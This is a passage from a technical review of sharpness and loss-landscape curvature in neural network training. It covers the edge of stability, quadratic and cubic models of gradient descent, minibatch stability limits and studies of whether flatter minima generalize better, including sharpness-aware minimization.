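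With η = 0.01 the sharpness rose to 200. The weights then oscillated along the steepest eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. Training did not diverge, however, and the loss began falling again, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. The next few Hessian eigenvalues also rose until they levelled off near the limit, so a network can have several about equally narrow directions.

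After a run with learning rate η = 2/200 had reached the edge, cutting η to 2/300 made the sharpness immediately begin to rise again. It stopped rising only when the run was back at the edge, now at a sharpness of 300. The cut made the narrowest direction about 18 percent narrower, although the data and the architecture were the same.

The effect was much larger for a standard image classifier, VGG, trained on all of CIFAR-10. With steps so small that training followed the gradient almost continuously, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps, whereas training at a learning rate of 0.16 finished in 329. The limit at that rate is a sharpness of 12.5, where the narrowest direction is about 13 times wider than at the peak.

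With cross-entropy, however, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training, because the loss has little curvature where the network is confident and correct. Sharpening is also weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The cause of sharpening is still unclear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that it is a property of the model and happens only if the sharpness would settle above its initial level and the effective learning rate allows the rise.

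### The cubic term that a quadratic leaves out

A quadratic can neither sharpen nor recover from an instability. Both need at least a cubic term, as a loss with two weights, x and s, shows:

L = ½(200 + s)x² − 50s.

The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley that slopes downwards as s increases. The curvature across the valley is 200 + s, so the valley narrows on the way down. The quadratic expansion at s = 0 keeps the terms 100x² and −50s and drops the cubic term ½sx². With η = 0.01, gradient descent on the full loss gives exactly

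new x = −(1 + 0.01s) x,

new s = s + 0.01(50 − ½x²).

While x is small, s rises by half a unit per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once s is positive, the curvature exceeds 200, and x changes sign and grows in size at every step, by 10 percent when s = 10. When x is larger than 10 in size, ½x² exceeds 50 and s falls. At a distance of 20 from the floor, it falls by 1.5 per step. This happens because the walls of the valley are higher where the valley is narrower, so the downhill direction on a wall points partly towards the wider part. Once s is negative, x shrinks, and the cycle starts again. Under the quadratic expansion at s = 10, x would instead keep growing by 10 percent a step, or by a factor of about 14,000 in 100 steps.

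Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived this cycle for general losses. If the weights are a distance x from a reference point along the steepest eigenvector, the cubic term adds ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss. The added term pushes each gradient step towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with x². They prove that gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if it were confined to weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along the steepest eigenvector. The proof assumes, among other things, that lowering the loss would otherwise raise the sharpness and that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η.

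Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, removed the restriction to one eigenvalue by averaging over the oscillations. If S is the sharpness and σ² the variance of the oscillation, the averaged weights in the case of one eigenvalue follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The variance must take the one value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. In the two-weight example this value is 100, which corresponds to an oscillation of size 10, and s then stops changing. In a test of the general version on a vision transformer, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. The predicted path stayed close to the real one, while the path of continuous gradient descent drifted away. The method works only for full-batch training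 and is less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy.

These results also limit how far the noise experiments described earlier apply. The quadratic formula for the variance of the weights has 2 − ηλ in the denominator, so it gives an infinite variance for a direction with ηλ = 2. The cubic term keeps the actual variance finite, and the quadratic formula can't predict it.

### Replaying language-model training on a quadratic

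Although a quadratic can't produce the edge of stability, it may still predict the loss for a while. Meterez and colleagues tested this on the 150-million-parameter transformers whose spectra they measured, trained on three billion tokens. They saved each model after every tenth of its run. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the token budget, replacing the loss with an expansion around the checkpoint. They kept Adam's state from the checkpoint and the original learning-rate schedule. They then averaged the resulting weights over recent steps, put them into the real network, and compared its loss with that of the original run.

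The experiments used two expansions. The linearized version makes the network's outputs a linear function of the weights but keeps the exact cross-entropy. The quadratic version also replaces the cross-entropy with its second-order expansion. Both have the Gauss–Newton matrix as their curvature at the checkpoint, so they omit the Hessian's residual term and have no negative curvature there. If the quadratic version predicts training well, it therefore doesn't follow that the ordinary second-order expansion of the loss, which uses the full Hessian, does too.

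The table shows how long each version predicted the fall in loss since the checkpoint to within 10 percent, as a percentage of the token budget. The highest possible value is 10 percent of the budget.

| Batch size | Version | From 10% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearized | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
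| 64 | Linearized | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearized | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

At batch size 1, the quadratic version failed almost at once when started from the 10 percent checkpoint, but lasted for about 30 million tokens from the 70 percent checkpoint and 270 million from the 90 percent checkpoint. Each step uses one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so 270 million tokens are about 260,000 steps. At batch size 1,024, a tenth of the training budget is fewer than 300 steps.

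The linearized version stayed accurate for at least as long as the quadratic one in every column of the table. They differ only in how they treat the cross-entropy, whose curvature changes as the network's probabilities change. Both versions failed early in training, so the main error at that stage comes from treating the network as linear.

The improvement late in training could come from the falling learning rate, so it doesn't show that the loss had become more quadratic. The learning rate followed a cosine curve from its peak down to a tenth of the peak, and was about 63 percent of the peak halfway through and 13 percent at the 90 percent checkpoint. Smaller steps keep the weights closer to the checkpoint, where any expansion is more accurate. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the quadratic version tracked the original runs very poorly. They suspect that the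 edge of stability is involved but leave the question open.

Predicting the loss well during training is also weak evidence that a quadratic model describes the basin well. The replays compare losses along the path that training takes, while the width of a basin depends on every direction. For example, the loss eˣ − x − 1 used earlier has its minimum at 0. Its second-order expansion at x = 0.2 has its lowest point at 0.019, and moving there lowers the loss by more than 99 percent. But for a tolerance of 2, the expansion puts the edges of the basin at −1.8 and 1.8, while the real edges are at −2.9 and 1.5.

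### Stability with minibatches

Minibatches lower the limit, because each one has its own curvature. Suppose the curvature along one direction is a random number h with mean λ and variance v/B, where B is the number of sequences in a minibatch. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh, which multiplies the average of x² by (1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B. This factor is below 1 if

η < 2λ / (λ² + v/B).

For large batches the condition is η < 2/λ, as before. For small batches the term v/B dominates and the condition becomes η/B < 2λ/v, so only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. With λ = 10 and v = 1,000, the largest stable learning rate is 0.198 at B = 1,024, 0.173 at B = 64 and 0.018 at B = 1. At batch size 1, a direction can therefore become unstable when its curvature is only about a tenth of 2/η. This fits the 2021 observation by Cohen and colleagues that training with small batches leads to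 lower sharpness, and that this sharpness cannot be calculated from the learning rate alone.

Meterez and colleagues tested which condition applies to their language models. At several checkpoints they froze Adam's rescaling and trained on the quadratic version of the loss, with the original learning rate and batch size multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4. They ran each combination with ten different data orders and counted a run as divergent if its loss reached 100. They had to leave out the one percent of sequences with the most extreme curvature. Otherwise rare tokens made nearly every combination diverge, because the frozen rescaling divides their gradients by almost zero.

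At the original batch size, half the original learning rate was always stable but the original learning rate sometimes was not, so the models had trained at no more than about twice the limit. Stability depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size at batch sizes 1 and 64, as in the noise-dominated case, and on the learning rate alone at 1,024. The results did not match the formula perfectly, because some stable combinations became unstable when Meterez and colleagues halved both the learning rate and the batch size. This should not happen if stability is judged by the average of x². A few extreme runs can make an average grow while a typical run stays stable, and they suspect that this happened in some of the training.

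Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, reached a partly different conclusion. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, and used the Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix. A negative eigenvalue makes 1 − ηλ larger than 1 at any learning rate, so the quadratic model always diverges, even though the real training was stable. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity.

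After the initial phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Even an eigenvalue that small quickly makes the quadratic model inaccurate. If ηλ_max is 2 and there is no momentum, an eigenvalue of −0.1λ_max makes a displacement grow by 20 percent per step, or about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. The spectra of Meterez and colleagues had much larger negative eigenvalues after Adam's rescaling. The two groups used different settings for Adam and different ways of estimating the eigenvalue, and either may explain the gap. Cai and colleagues point out that a single minibatch tends to exaggerate negative curvature. They found that the steepest eigenvector was similar across ten minibatches, but the eigenvectors of the most negative curvature were nearly perpendicular. The narrowest direction therefore reflects the data as a whole much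 more than the direction of most negative curvature does.

To isolate the effect of positive curvature, Cai and colleagues added a quadratic penalty just strong enough to cancel the negative eigenvalues. In one run, the corrected model was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times, so the training learning rate was close to the stability limit. The same was true at many, but not all, other checkpoints. It was no longer true at small batch sizes, and often not after a cut in the learning rate. One run used a peak learning rate far above the best one, about ten times the estimated limit, and ended with a higher loss.

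Meterez and colleagues dispute the result for small batches. Cai and colleagues simulated at most 50 steps, which cover very few tokens at a small batch size, so an instability caused by differences between minibatches may not have time to develop. Meterez and colleagues used the same number of tokens at each batch size. Their criticism is plausible, but their small-batch runs therefore had far more steps, and they also used a different curvature matrix. Both groups agree that large-batch training runs close to the limit while the learning rate is high.

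### Critical sharpness

Most of these measurements need many Hessian-vector products, which take a lot of computation for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, propose a measure that needs less, the critical sharpness 2/η_c. Here η_c is the critical learning rate, the smallest one at which the next training update would raise the loss. They double or halve a guess until they bracket η_c, then narrow the bracket by bisection. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

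For a quadratic loss and an update along the gradient g, a step of size η changes the loss by −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀHg. The change is zero at η = 2|g|²/(gᵀHg), so

critical sharpness = gᵀHg / |g|².

The critical sharpness is the curvature in the direction of the gradient, so it never exceeds λ_max and can be far below it. In the three-weight example with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, if the weights are 0.01, 0.1 and 1 away from the minimum along the respective eigenvectors, the critical sharpness is 99. If the displacement along the steepest eigenvector is zero and the other two are unchanged, it falls to 0.99, although the minimum is just as narrow.

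Kalra and colleagues found such a gap when they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with full batches. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose steadily, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the limit. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start. In small transformers trained with Adam, critical sharpness followed the same trends as the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian but stayed below it. Critical sharpness is thus a reasonable guide to trends, and under the quadratic approximation it gives an upper bound on the narrowest width.

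Kalra and colleagues also used it to compare losses on different kinds of text. They computed updates for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from mixtures of mathematics and general web text, and measured how far each update could go before the loss on a particular kind of text rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other tasks. The curves for the different tasks crossed at about 70 percent web text. Fine-tuning tests gave a similar figure. With 60 percent web text, the model improved at mathematics while keeping its score on a test of general knowledge. The width depends on the data, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

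### How the learning-rate schedule sets the narrowest width

Language models usually train with a learning rate that rises at the start, a phase called warmup. Zhou and colleagues use the early fall in their transformers' sharpness, described in the previous section, to explain warmup. When they shortened warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, and higher peak learning rates gave larger spikes. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate for peaks from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, but not at 2⁻⁷. The explanation is plausible, but they tracked eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, and stability under Adam depends on the rescaled Hessian.

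Adam's limit also differs from 2/η. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it is

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9 this is 38/η. The limit applies to curvature after Adam's rescaling, and the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the rescaled sharpness stays at the limit. For a model trained with Adam, the learning rate therefore constrains the narrowest width in Adam's coordinates, not in the original units of the weights.

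As the learning rate falls, the limit rises and the sharpness can increase further. In the small transformers of Kalra and colleagues, the rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate decayed. The critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B fell early in its training on four trillion tokens and then rose until the end. It kept rising during a later stage on 50 billion tokens, when the learning rate fell to zero. Cai and colleagues found that the sharpness could return to the limit after a moderate cut in the learning rate, but stayed below it for the rest of the run after a large enough cut.

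If the sharpness rises tenfold when the learning rate is cut to a tenth, the narrowest direction becomes about 3.2 times narrower in the coordinates that govern stability. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore end training with different worst-case widths just because one had a longer or deeper learning-rate decay.

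## Studies of whether wider minima generalize better

If a longer learning-rate decay leaves a network in a narrower minimum, this matters in practice mainly when the network does worse on new data as a result. According to the flat-minima hypothesis, networks at wider minima generalize better than networks at narrower minima that fit their training data about equally well. Researchers measure generalization either by the error on test data not used in training or by the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance.

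### Why width might matter

Weights in a wide region need less precision, so they take fewer bits to describe. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) links this to the theory that models with shorter descriptions generalize better. This is a stronger argument for a large volume than for a wide narrowest direction. If the description uses coordinates along the eigenvectors, making one direction 100 times narrower lengthens it by only about 6.6 bits, even in a network with a million weights. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also held that flatness alone is not enough, and that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

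In a different argument, the test loss is a copy of the training loss, shifted sideways. If the shift is δ along a direction with curvature λ, the test loss at the training minimum is ½λδ² above its lowest value. A shift of 0.1 raises the test loss by 0.5 where the curvature is 100 and by 0.005 where it is 1. If the shift is random, with the same variance in every direction, the expected increase is proportional to the Hessian trace, so this argument supports the average-case width.

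It also assumes that the shift is equally large at wide and narrow minima, which is doubtful. Take one direction with curvature λ and a training set of n random examples. The random choice of examples adds a random slope to the loss, with variance c/n, where c is the variance of a single example's gradient. This moves the minimum by the slope divided by λ, so the shift has variance c/(nλ²), and the expected rise in test loss is

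½λ × c/(nλ²) = c/(2nλ).

If the loss is the negative log-probability and the model matches the true distribution, c equals λ, and the rise is 1/(2n) regardless of the curvature. The data determine the weights more precisely in steep directions, which exactly offsets the steepness. Neural networks violate the assumptions of this calculation, so width may still matter for them, but the shift argument does not establish that it does.

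### Batch size and learning rate

Keskar and colleagues drew attention to the hypothesis that wider minima generalize better with an experiment on six small networks for images and speech. They trained each network with Adam until the loss stopped improving, once with minibatches of 256 examples and once with minibatches of a tenth of the data, and repeated every run from five starting points. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the solution for the highest loss and expressing the increase over the solution's loss as a percentage of one plus that loss.

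| Network and data | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.2 | 205 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 1.4 | 311 | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 28.6 | 707 | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 925 | 89.2% | 87.3% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 259 | 49.6% | 46.5% |
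| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 12.8 | 422 | 63.1% | 57.8% |

Keskar and colleagues found that large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases. The size of the increase in sharpness did not match the size of the drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by three points. At the sharp minima, the loss was steep in only about 5 percent of directions. Remedies such as data augmentation shrank the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

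Increasing the batch size also means far fewer updates in the same number of epochs, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small batches carry the weights farther from their starting point. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites work that attributes the accuracy gap to the number of updates and closes it by adjusting that number. It also reports training on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, using a learning rate raised in proportion to the batch size and warmed up gradually.

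Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argued that the important quantity is the ratio of the learning rate η to the batch size S. They assumed a quadratic bowl with zero loss at the bottom and gradient noise whose covariance equals the Hessian. The cloud of weights is then round, with variance η/(2S) in every direction, and the average loss is

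(η/4S) tr(H).

If two runs end with the same average loss, the one with the larger ratio of learning rate η to batch size S must therefore have the smaller Hessian trace. This relies on an assumption about the noise that is doubtful for cross-entropy, as discussed in the section on noise experiments. In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, networks trained with a larger ratio had a smaller largest Hessian eigenvalue and higher validation accuracy. Raising η and S by the same factor changed little until the factor became large. With 12,000 training images, validation accuracy fell from 83.0 to 81.0 percent when both were 11 times larger.

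Since η/S affects both noise and width, these correlations do not show which of the two matters for accuracy. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, separated noise from width by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to 99 percent training accuracy under many settings. When they raised η and S together, test accuracy stayed about the same while the largest eigenvalue fell. At a batch size of 5,000, the eigenvalue was close to 2/η, the limit from the previous section, so larger learning rates gave wider minima, but beyond some point they did not improve test accuracy. Some small-batch runs had eigenvalues similar to those of large-batch runs but were much more accurate.

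The largest eigenvalue also did not track accuracy when Kaur and colleagues changed other parts of training. Very strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered both the eigenvalue and the accuracy. Batch normalization improved large-batch accuracy at high learning rates without consistently lowering the eigenvalue. These results are strong evidence that the largest eigenvalue does not explain the benefits of small batches, at least in this kind of network. They are weaker evidence about the trace or the volume, which Kaur and colleagues did not measure.

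### Comparisons across many models

The experiments above used small classifiers, and most varied one or two training settings. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the hypothesis on larger models and varied many settings at once. They mainly used worst-case adaptive sharpness, which is the largest increase in loss when each weight can change by up to the same small percentage. They computed its rank correlation with test error, which is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher error, and −1 if it always has the lower error.

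"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" reports a near-zero or negative correlation between sharpness and test error for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. The paper also covers 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Among these, the flatter models did consistently worse on altered images, such as sketches. The learning rate is the likely reason. A high rate gave flatter solutions, but it also moved the weights further from the original CLIP model, whose features were more robust.

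Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. On one test of sentence inference, the copies' error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent, but their correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04. All the copies had the same learning rate and batch size, so differences in those settings cannot explain the result. However, the comparison also leaves out the differences in width that those settings produce.

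They then trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1 percent training error. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs before measuring sharpness. For the transformers, it could be as low as −0.68. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error.

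A simple model helps explain why the best measure of sharpness depends on the data. Suppose a network's prediction is linear in its inputs, and each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, and for inputs that vary equally and independently, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) give 4 for both measures, while (2, 2, 2, 2) give an average-case sharpness of 8 and a worst-case sharpness of 2. The first list is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second by the worst-case measure. The average-case ranking is more likely to be right if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case ranking if all of them matter equally.

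Newer results are also mixed. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and Muon, an optimizer that transforms each layer's update as a whole matrix. At a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalization gap within each optimizer, with coefficients of 0.45 to 0.69. But Muon's solutions had less than half the adaptive sharpness of the other optimizers' solutions without a correspondingly smaller gap. With a decaying learning rate, SGD's validation accuracy rose from 80 to 92 percent, and the correlation disappeared.

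Sharpness can also reflect what a network has to learn. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that when networks were trained to separate two classes of artificial data, tighter boundaries between the classes could make the minima sharper even when the networks generalized perfectly. Fan and colleagues, discussed earlier, similarly found that training on more correctly labelled data gives smaller basins and better generalization. Comparing widths is therefore more informative when the networks have learned similar functions from the same data.

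### Sharpness-aware minimization

If width improves generalization, training for width should help. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed the most widely used method of this kind, known as SAM. Their motivation was a theorem that, with high probability, bounds the expected loss on new data by

(highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights) + h(|w|²/ρ²),

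where h is an increasing function and |w| is the length of the weight vector. A wide minimum keeps the first term small even for a large ρ, and a large ρ makes the second term small.

Finding the highest loss within the ball exactly would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g on a minibatch and move uphill from the current weights w to w + ρg/|g|.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point, go back to w, and apply the new gradient there as an ordinary update.

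Each update needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as usual.

The loss ½(200 + s)x², which is the valley from the previous section without its downward slope, shows how this widens a minimum. Near the floor, the gradient points almost straight across the valley, so the uphill step lands about ρ away from the floor. The slope along s there is about ½ρ², so each update lowers s by about ½ηρ². Ordinary gradient descent would barely move s, because the slope along s is zero on the floor. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the curvature across the valley falls by one unit in about 200,000 steps.

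In the four-weight example of Wen and colleagues, SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue when each step used all the data, and the trace when each step used one example. They proved that this holds more generally if ρ and η are small and the minima form a smooth surface on which the number of non-zero eigenvalues is constant. With all the data, the gradient gradually lines up with the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue, so the uphill step comes to measure the curvature in that direction. With one example, the loss at an exact fit is curved in only one direction if the network has one output, so the largest eigenvalue of that example's Hessian is also its trace. Averaging over examples gives the trace of the whole Hessian. For batch sizes in between, the gradient need not line up with the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue.

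Foret and colleagues found that SAM lowered the error of a wide residual network from 3.5 to 2.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8 to 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100. They let the runs without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs to make up for SAM's extra computation. On ImageNet, the error of a 152-layer network fell from 20.3 to 18.4 percent. The gains were much larger when many training labels were wrong. With 80 percent noise in the CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy on clean test images was 77.9 percent with SAM and 26.2 percent with SGD.

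SAM also made the minima wider. In one network the largest eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it, so the narrowest direction was almost five times wider. But the rest of the spectrum shifted as well, so the better generalization could come from the trace, the volume or something unrelated to curvature. Two of Foret and colleagues' results make the largest eigenvalue an unlikely cause. SAM generalized better when they computed the uphill step separately for smaller groups of examples, which, according to Wen and colleagues' analysis, shifts SAM from reducing the largest eigenvalue towards reducing the trace. Sharpness measured on smaller groups also predicted the generalization gap better.

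SAM's approximation may also affect its results. In an initial test, Foret and colleagues found that differentiating the uphill step exactly gave worse results than ignoring that derivative, even though the exact version follows the intended objective more closely. Kaur and colleagues found that with large batches, a larger ρ still lowered the largest eigenvalue but no longer raised test accuracy, and sometimes reduced it. However, *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that an explicit penalty on eigenvalues improves SAM. Such a penalty also changes the path of training, so an improvement does not show that the final width is the cause.

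### Recent tests on transformers

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether flatness is enough for good generalization by training small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113. On this task, networks often memorize the training examples first and only much later, and suddenly, start answering new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Harwani trained the networks with SAM, weight decay, both or neither, and counted a run as successful if training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99 percent.

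SAM alone found the flattest minima, but none of its 180 runs generalized, so a low largest eigenvalue was not sufficient. With weight decay, with or without SAM, 99 percent of 200 runs generalized. Adding SAM to weight decay reduced the number of epochs needed to generalize by up to a factor of four, or about a factor of two in gradient computations.

Part of the flatness may come from the networks' confidence, however. In one setting, the networks trained with neither method had a largest eigenvalue of 0.002 and a validation accuracy of 31 percent, while those trained with weight decay had 0.055 and almost perfect accuracy. The loss was cross-entropy, whose curvature approaches zero as a network becomes more confident on its training examples, and weight decay limits this confidence by keeping the weights small. Comparing the networks at equal confidence would test the hypothesis better.

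Harwani also constructed two networks by hand for a simpler problem, in which the input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. One network memorizes, with a separate hidden unit for each training example. The other generalizes, with a hidden unit for each combination of the first few inputs. The Hessian trace can't distinguish the two networks because it is the same for both, but weight decay can, because the generalizing network has much smaller weights.

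The largest eigenvalue does distinguish the two networks, but it is higher for the one that generalizes. With 20 inputs, 1,000 training examples, hidden units that each take two inputs, and a scale parameter of 1, both networks have a trace of 22. The memorizing network spreads its curvature evenly over 1,000 directions, so its largest eigenvalue is 0.022. In the generalizing network, about a quarter of the examples share each hidden unit, and the largest eigenvalue is about 1, which makes its narrowest direction almost seven times narrower. Harwani explains SAM's speed-up by showing that it can make the memorizing network unstable where gradient descent would not. But at this scale the generalizing network would become unstable first because its largest eigenvalue is higher, so the explanation requires some other difference between the networks.

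There is still little direct evidence on whether wider minima generalize better in language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) observes that hardly anyone had studied how sharpness relates to generalization under LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices.

Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*, tested a rule that sets the learning rate close to 2 divided by the current sharpness. The weights then oscillate and drift towards wider parts of the valley, as at the edge of stability. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 400 steps, the largest eigenvalue fell from 1,475 to 27, compared with 486 under AdamW, a standard optimizer. The narrowest direction was about four times wider than with AdamW, but validation loss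 was worse, at 3.28 against 3.18. When they used the rule for the first 500 steps of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B and then switched to Adam, the minimum stayed wider than with Adam alone, but the test perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 1 percent higher.

Caporali and colleagues designed the rule to find flat minima, not to test whether wider minima generalize better, and it may simply have fitted the text less well in the same number of steps. The result still shows that widening a language model's minimum in its narrowest direction does not always improve the model's predictions.

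### The Hessian and the Jacobian

The forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* objects on theoretical grounds to explaining generalization by the width of minima. It argues that the Hessian mostly restates the Jacobian, which lists how much each output changes with each weight, so one might as well study the Jacobian directly. The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual, as described in the section on spectra. The Gauss–Newton matrix combines the Jacobian with the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The post calls derivatives with respect to the outputs "obviously boring" because they do not refer to the weights. The Jacobian already matters for generalization because it determines how a training step on one example changes the outputs for others. These influences make up the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool in theories of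 generalization. The author has no strong opinion about the importance of the residual and calls parts of the argument speculative.

The objection is largely right for a network that fits its data exactly under squared error. The residual is then zero, and the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues are those of the kernel on the training examples, divided by the number of examples. But the eigenvalues leave out much of what the kernel contains, including how it relates to the labels and to new inputs. For example, if a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, its Hessian under squared error depends only on the inputs. A model trained on correct labels therefore has the same width in every direction as one trained on shuffled labels, although only the model trained on correct labels generalizes. In deeper networks the labels affect the Hessian because they affect which weights training reaches.

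A commenter replied that singular learning theory resolves the problem. The commenter agreed that second derivatives are a flawed guide, since networks have so many degenerate directions, but argued that the intuition about broad basins is largely correct if the learning coefficient replaces the Hessian. They conceded that ordinary training is not Bayesian, but pointed to evidence that the Bayesian quantities are relevant anyway. Some newer evidence supports this. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of the coefficient from training data tracked the onset of generalization in small networks. The reply supports a different measure of breadth that ignores the narrowest direction, and does not rebut the objection to Hessian eigenvalues.

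*TPV* (Arpit, 2026) uses the Jacobian J directly to measure how much a trained network's predictions vary under small random noise in its weights. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, this variance is proportional to the trace of JᵀJ averaged over inputs, so it is an average-case measure of width. In 324 small synthetic experiments, the variance on training inputs closely matched the variance on test inputs, whether or not the network generalized.

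For squared error and noiseless labels, the disturbed network's expected test error is this variance plus the undisturbed network's squared error. Width directly affects only the variance. Arpit found that a smaller variance went with a lower test loss when the training loss was low, but the relation typically reversed when the training loss was high.
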